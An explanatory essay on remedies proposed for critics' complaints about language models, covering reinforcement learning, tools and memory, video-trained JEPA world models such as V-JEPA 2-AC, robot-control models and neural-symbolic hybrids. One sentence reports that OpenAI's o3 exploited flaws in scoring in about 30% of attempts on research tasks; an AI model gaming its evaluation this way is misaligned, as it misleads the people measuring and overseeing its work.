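In January 2025 DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to a model that had previously only learned to predict text. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of weights stayed the same, so greater size can't explain the improvement.

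Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its solutions are wrong, because every score equals the average. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yang Yue and his colleagues found in 2025 that, with this many attempts, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. They interpreted this as evidence that the training had made existing abilities more reliable rather than adding new ones. Researchers at Nvidia replied that a model trained for much longer solved some puzzles that the original never solved. Even if Yue is right, reliability matters a great deal to an agent that has to get 200 steps right.

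In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that a system can't get far beyond human knowledge by imitating it. They want agents to learn over months or years from their own actions and observations, with rewards based on the consequences of those actions. This would remove the problem that raters reward whatever they believe. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it relies on her beliefs about baking, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it turned out. Silver and Sutton cite as evidence AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more through its own attempts at proofs.

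Proofs are unusually easy to check, however, because a computer can do it in seconds. More often, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, a person has to judge a system's output. Checking can also take much longer, since a cake takes an hour to bake and a medical treatment may take years to show its effects. Even a measurable result may differ from what the developers wanted. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks.

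Browning and LeCun list experimenting among the sources of human understanding, so they have reason to welcome this remedy when an agent can experiment on something richer than text. The remedy doesn't give an agent its own goals, though, because somebody still chooses the reward.

### Tools and lasting memory

Tools also address agency, since they let a model's outputs have effects, and they give the model access to facts it never learned. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of a set of short factual questions correctly from memory, while a version with web search answered 90% correctly.

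An agent needs memory to learn from the results of its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses them to change how it chooses its actions. A model with fixed weights can make that change only through what it reads. Suppose the agent that repaired the online shop's software writes in a file that refunds break whenever somebody changes the rounding rule. If the harness puts this note into the prompt a month later, the agent will behave differently because of what happened to it, although its weights are the same. The best recent evidence that memory matters is GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning, though those games tested memory within a task rather than over months.

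Notes preserve only what the system can put into words. If Browning and LeCun are right about the limits of language, notes will preserve skills badly. Someone who couldn't form new habits might write excellent notes on cycling and still be unable to ride. Developers can avoid this problem by training the model further on a record of its work, which changes its weights. But the new training may damage older abilities, and the model may learn a mistake in the record and keep repeating it.

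### Training on images and video

Training on images and video addresses the alleged lack of a world model, and perhaps of grounding. A network can process patches of a picture much as it processes words, so it can learn from a film how a cup tips over, even if nobody has described this in words.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested whether a network could learn about motion before it learned any language. They trained it on video without captions and only afterwards connected it to a language model. They then tested the combined system on MVP, which asks the same question about two almost identical videos that have different right answers. A system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so it can't succeed by recognising the scene and guessing what usually happens. The combined system scored 44.5%, the best result at the time for a system of its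 size. Random guessing would score 25%, and people score about 93%.

This partly supports Browning and LeCun, since knowledge the network acquired without words helped a language model answer questions in words. But the system was still far behind people, so adding video had not produced a human understanding of motion. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

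LeCun's main remedy for the lack of a world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of the missing part of a scene rather than every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a swaying tree.

In V-JEPA 2 the method works as follows. Let *y* be a short video and *x* the same video with many of its patches hidden. An encoder, *E*, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers. A predictor, *P*, receives these lists together with markers, Δ, that indicate where and when the hidden patches belong, and it outputs a list for each hidden patch. A second encoder sees the whole video and supplies the lists that the predictor should have produced. The penalty is

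*L* = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁

where *Ē* is the second encoder. The bars mean that one adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. If the predictor outputs (0.8, −0.2) and the second encoder outputs (1.0, 0.1), the penalty is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. No pixel appears in this comparison.

The method would fail without a further safeguard. Suppose both encoders output (0, 0) for every patch of every video. The predictor could then output (0, 0) every time and the penalty would be zero, although the network had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen because a JEPA helps to determine the targets it is trained to predict, whereas the video alone determines the targets for a network that predicts pixels.

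V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against collapse. One is a stop-gradient, written "sg", which lets training move the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. Also, the second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. After each training step they might become, for instance, 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the first encoder's new ones. These safeguards make collapse unlikely but not impossible, because the constant solution still has a penalty of zero.

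Another safeguard penalises collapse directly. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) uses a method by Randall Balestriero and LeCun that treats a batch of representations as a cloud of points, measures the cloud along many random directions, and penalises the network if the points don't spread out in a bell curve. Identical representations would fall on a single point in every direction, so the penalty would be large. When Fu and colleagues removed this safeguard from an earlier model, linear probes on a simulated task had an *R*² of 0.00, no better than always guessing the average.

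In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) describe a third solution, which fits less well with LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction. They trained the second encoder to predict pixels and then froze it, so it couldn't collapse along with the first. They report that the resulting networks did better than V-JEPA 2's encoders on a range of tests and needed less computation. Predicting pixels can therefore teach a network enough to provide useful targets, even if it is a poor final task.

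JEPAs may also discard unpredictable details that matter, such as whether a tossed coin lands heads or tails when someone has bet on it. The usual predictor also outputs a single guess, even when a ball might roll to either side of a post. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that can represent several possible futures, but says that researchers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

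### V-JEPA 2 in two unfamiliar laboratories

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Scale helped here too, as more videos, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. But a network trained only on video can't predict the effects of its own actions. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". It is close to the kind of model LeCun says planning requires, because it predicts the next state from the present state and an action.

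To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The robot then plans like this:

1. It encodes the goal photograph and the present view from its camera.
2. It generates 800 possible movements at random.
3. It predicts the representation that each movement would lead to, and measures how far this is from the representation of the goal.
4. It generates new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
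5. It makes the chosen movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which outputs movements without predicting their results. Each success rate below covers 20 trials, 10 in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a place | 100% | 100% |
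| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo on every task that involved an object. Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements and V-JEPA 2-AC from about 23,000, so the amount of robot data can't explain the difference. However, Octo is a much smaller network and had no comparable training on video, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from planning.

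In one laboratory the researchers also tried Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had adapted to predict the results of a robot's movements. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. This supports LeCun's view that predicting full video is a slow way to plan, at least on the computer they used.

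V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and moving a box than at just grasping one. Small samples may be part of the reason, but the robot also had more help with the longer task. People divided that task into steps by giving the robot three photographs, which showed the object in its grip, near its destination and in place. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move.

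### What followed in 2026

V-JEPA 2 was penalised only for errors in predicting hidden patches, so its training did little to make it record exactly where visible things were. In *V-JEPA 2.1* (March 2026), Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues applied the penalty to visible patches as well and raised the success rate for grasping by 20 points. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains that earlier models estimated depth poorly and closed the gripper too early. V-JEPA 2 had therefore left out some of the detail that a robot needs, and the improvement came from training the model to capture more of it.

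*H-JEPA* (2026), an October paper by Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three others, addresses the need for people to divide up tasks. It stacks several JEPAs, and the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), the top level plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the level below. Planning this way did better than planning at a single level and used less computation. The researchers also tested plans against recordings of real robots, but have not yet tested the method on a robot that acts and responds to what it sees.

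LeWAM learns to propose sensible movements while it learns to predict their results, so it doesn't have to start its search from random movements. It reached its goal in 93.5% of attempts on ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA. When Fu and colleagues set goals 100 steps away in four of the tasks, LeWAM's success rate fell to 46.2% and LeWorldModel's to 10.9%, so planning far ahead is still difficult even in simulation.

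LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has published few results but had raised $1.03 billion by March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, has said that the company is still researching and building, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, and it has not announced any product plans. He and LeCun both worked on *H-JEPA*, which gives some idea of the company's direction, but its results so far don't show that the approach can match language models outside robotics.

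Other researchers accept LeCun's emphasis on world models but not his decision to leave out pixels. In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts a change in an internal state and then turns that state back into video. Its developers say this lets people check the predictions against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). That is an advantage over a JEPA, whose predictions are lists of numbers that nobody can check by looking. So far, however, the claims about PAN 2's performance come only from its developers.

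### Language models that control robots

Another way to connect language with the physical world is to have a language model output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divides each part of a movement, such as how far to move left or how much to close the gripper, into 256 steps and writes the movement as a short series of numbers. The model can then learn to continue the text "pick up the apple" with the right numbers, as it learned to continue other text. This addresses both agency and grounding, because the word "apple" comes to guide what the gripper does to an apple.

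RT-2's developers tested whether training on web data helps a robot deal with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained only on robot data and the other also trained on text and images from the web. The network trained only on robot data succeeded in about 9% of trials, and the other in about 44%. A model can therefore use what it learned from people's words and pictures to handle things it has never touched. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from text alone, since the web data included images.

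A later model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, did chores such as tidying kitchens in homes where it had never trained. In 2025 the company reported that after training in about 100 other homes, the model did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes.

These models learn mostly by imitating people who steer robots, and they can choose a good movement without predicting what it will lead to. LeCun would say they still lack the kind of world model that planning needs. Some researchers are combining the two approaches. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a robot's movements and its predictions together on top of V-JEPA's representations. It also describes VLA-JEPA, a system that adds this kind of prediction to a model already trained on language and images.

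### Joining a network to symbolic search

Symbolic systems address the alleged lack of structure most directly, since they consist of explicit parts and rules. Their weakness is in searching for solutions. LeCun recalls that in the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program that was supposed to solve any problem for which it could recognise a solution. But the number of possibilities usually grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. For example, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips through 20 cities. A neural network can help by suggesting which possibilities to examine, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

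AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, combines a symbolic program with a language model. The symbolic program uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a geometry problem. When it gets stuck, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the program tries again. On 30 problems based on those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25. GPT-4 alone solved none. Marcus can cite this in favour of hybrids, although the language model was also a network that had learned from examples what to suggest.

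In program synthesis, a neural network writes the symbolic part. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program, runs and scores each new version, and keeps the best ones to change further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method before it, known since 1969, needed 49.

A program can also be a world model, and it can avoid the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found in the taxi networks. If a program stores only the taxi's current corner and destination and looks up the streets from there, it has to treat every route to that corner alike. But somebody or something has to choose the right parts for the program, which is much harder when it models a pile of wet stones than when it models a street map. If a language model writes the program, the language model itself may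 also be no more coherent than before.

### Where the critics disagree about remedies

Browning and LeCun blame the shallowness of language models on language, so they should expect a system to understand more as it learns from video, movement and experiment. In a September 2026 talk in Paris, LeCun still said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented JEPA as a better one, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

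Floridi and colleagues hold that images, tools and robot sensors, like language, only add more representations. This view would rule out nearly every remedy above, but it has the difficulty that the eye also encodes what it sees.

V-JEPA 2-AC shows where the two sides disagree. It reaches for a cup in an unfamiliar room with a robot arm, predicts what the arm will do, checks the result and corrects the movement. Browning and LeCun can see this as a small amount of the nonlinguistic understanding that GPT-3 lacked. Floridi and colleagues can correctly reply that people filmed the videos, steered the robot arm in the recordings and photographed the goal. A future robot might collect all its training data itself by wandering around a house and dropping things. Browning and LeCun would have less reason to call that robot's understanding shallow, but Floridi and colleagues would still object,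 since they count a robot's own sensor readings as representations too.

The two sides also give different practical advice. Floridi and colleagues recommend better-chosen texts, tools and verification, because these increase the number of situations in which a model says only what a careful person could conclude. They allow that a model's answer can amount to knowledge, but hold that the user's experience ties it to the actual world. LeCun wants to build systems that can predict the results of an intervention, and gives medical treatment as an example. A hospital that followed Floridi and colleagues would give its doctors a language model with a good search tool and have them check its answers. One that followed LeCun would also want a system that could predict how a patient would respond to a drug, which no search tool can do for a patient nobody has written about.

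These critics largely agree on accountability. Browning and LeCun's argument that chatbots aren't bound by norms applies equally to a robot with an excellent world model, which could still easily break a promise. Reinforcement learning can penalise the robot for breaking promises, but Floridi and colleagues deny that it would treat the penalty as a reason. Lasting memory comes closest to helping, because people can hardly hold an agent to a promise it has no record of making. But an agent that remembers its promise may still have nothing to lose by breaking it.
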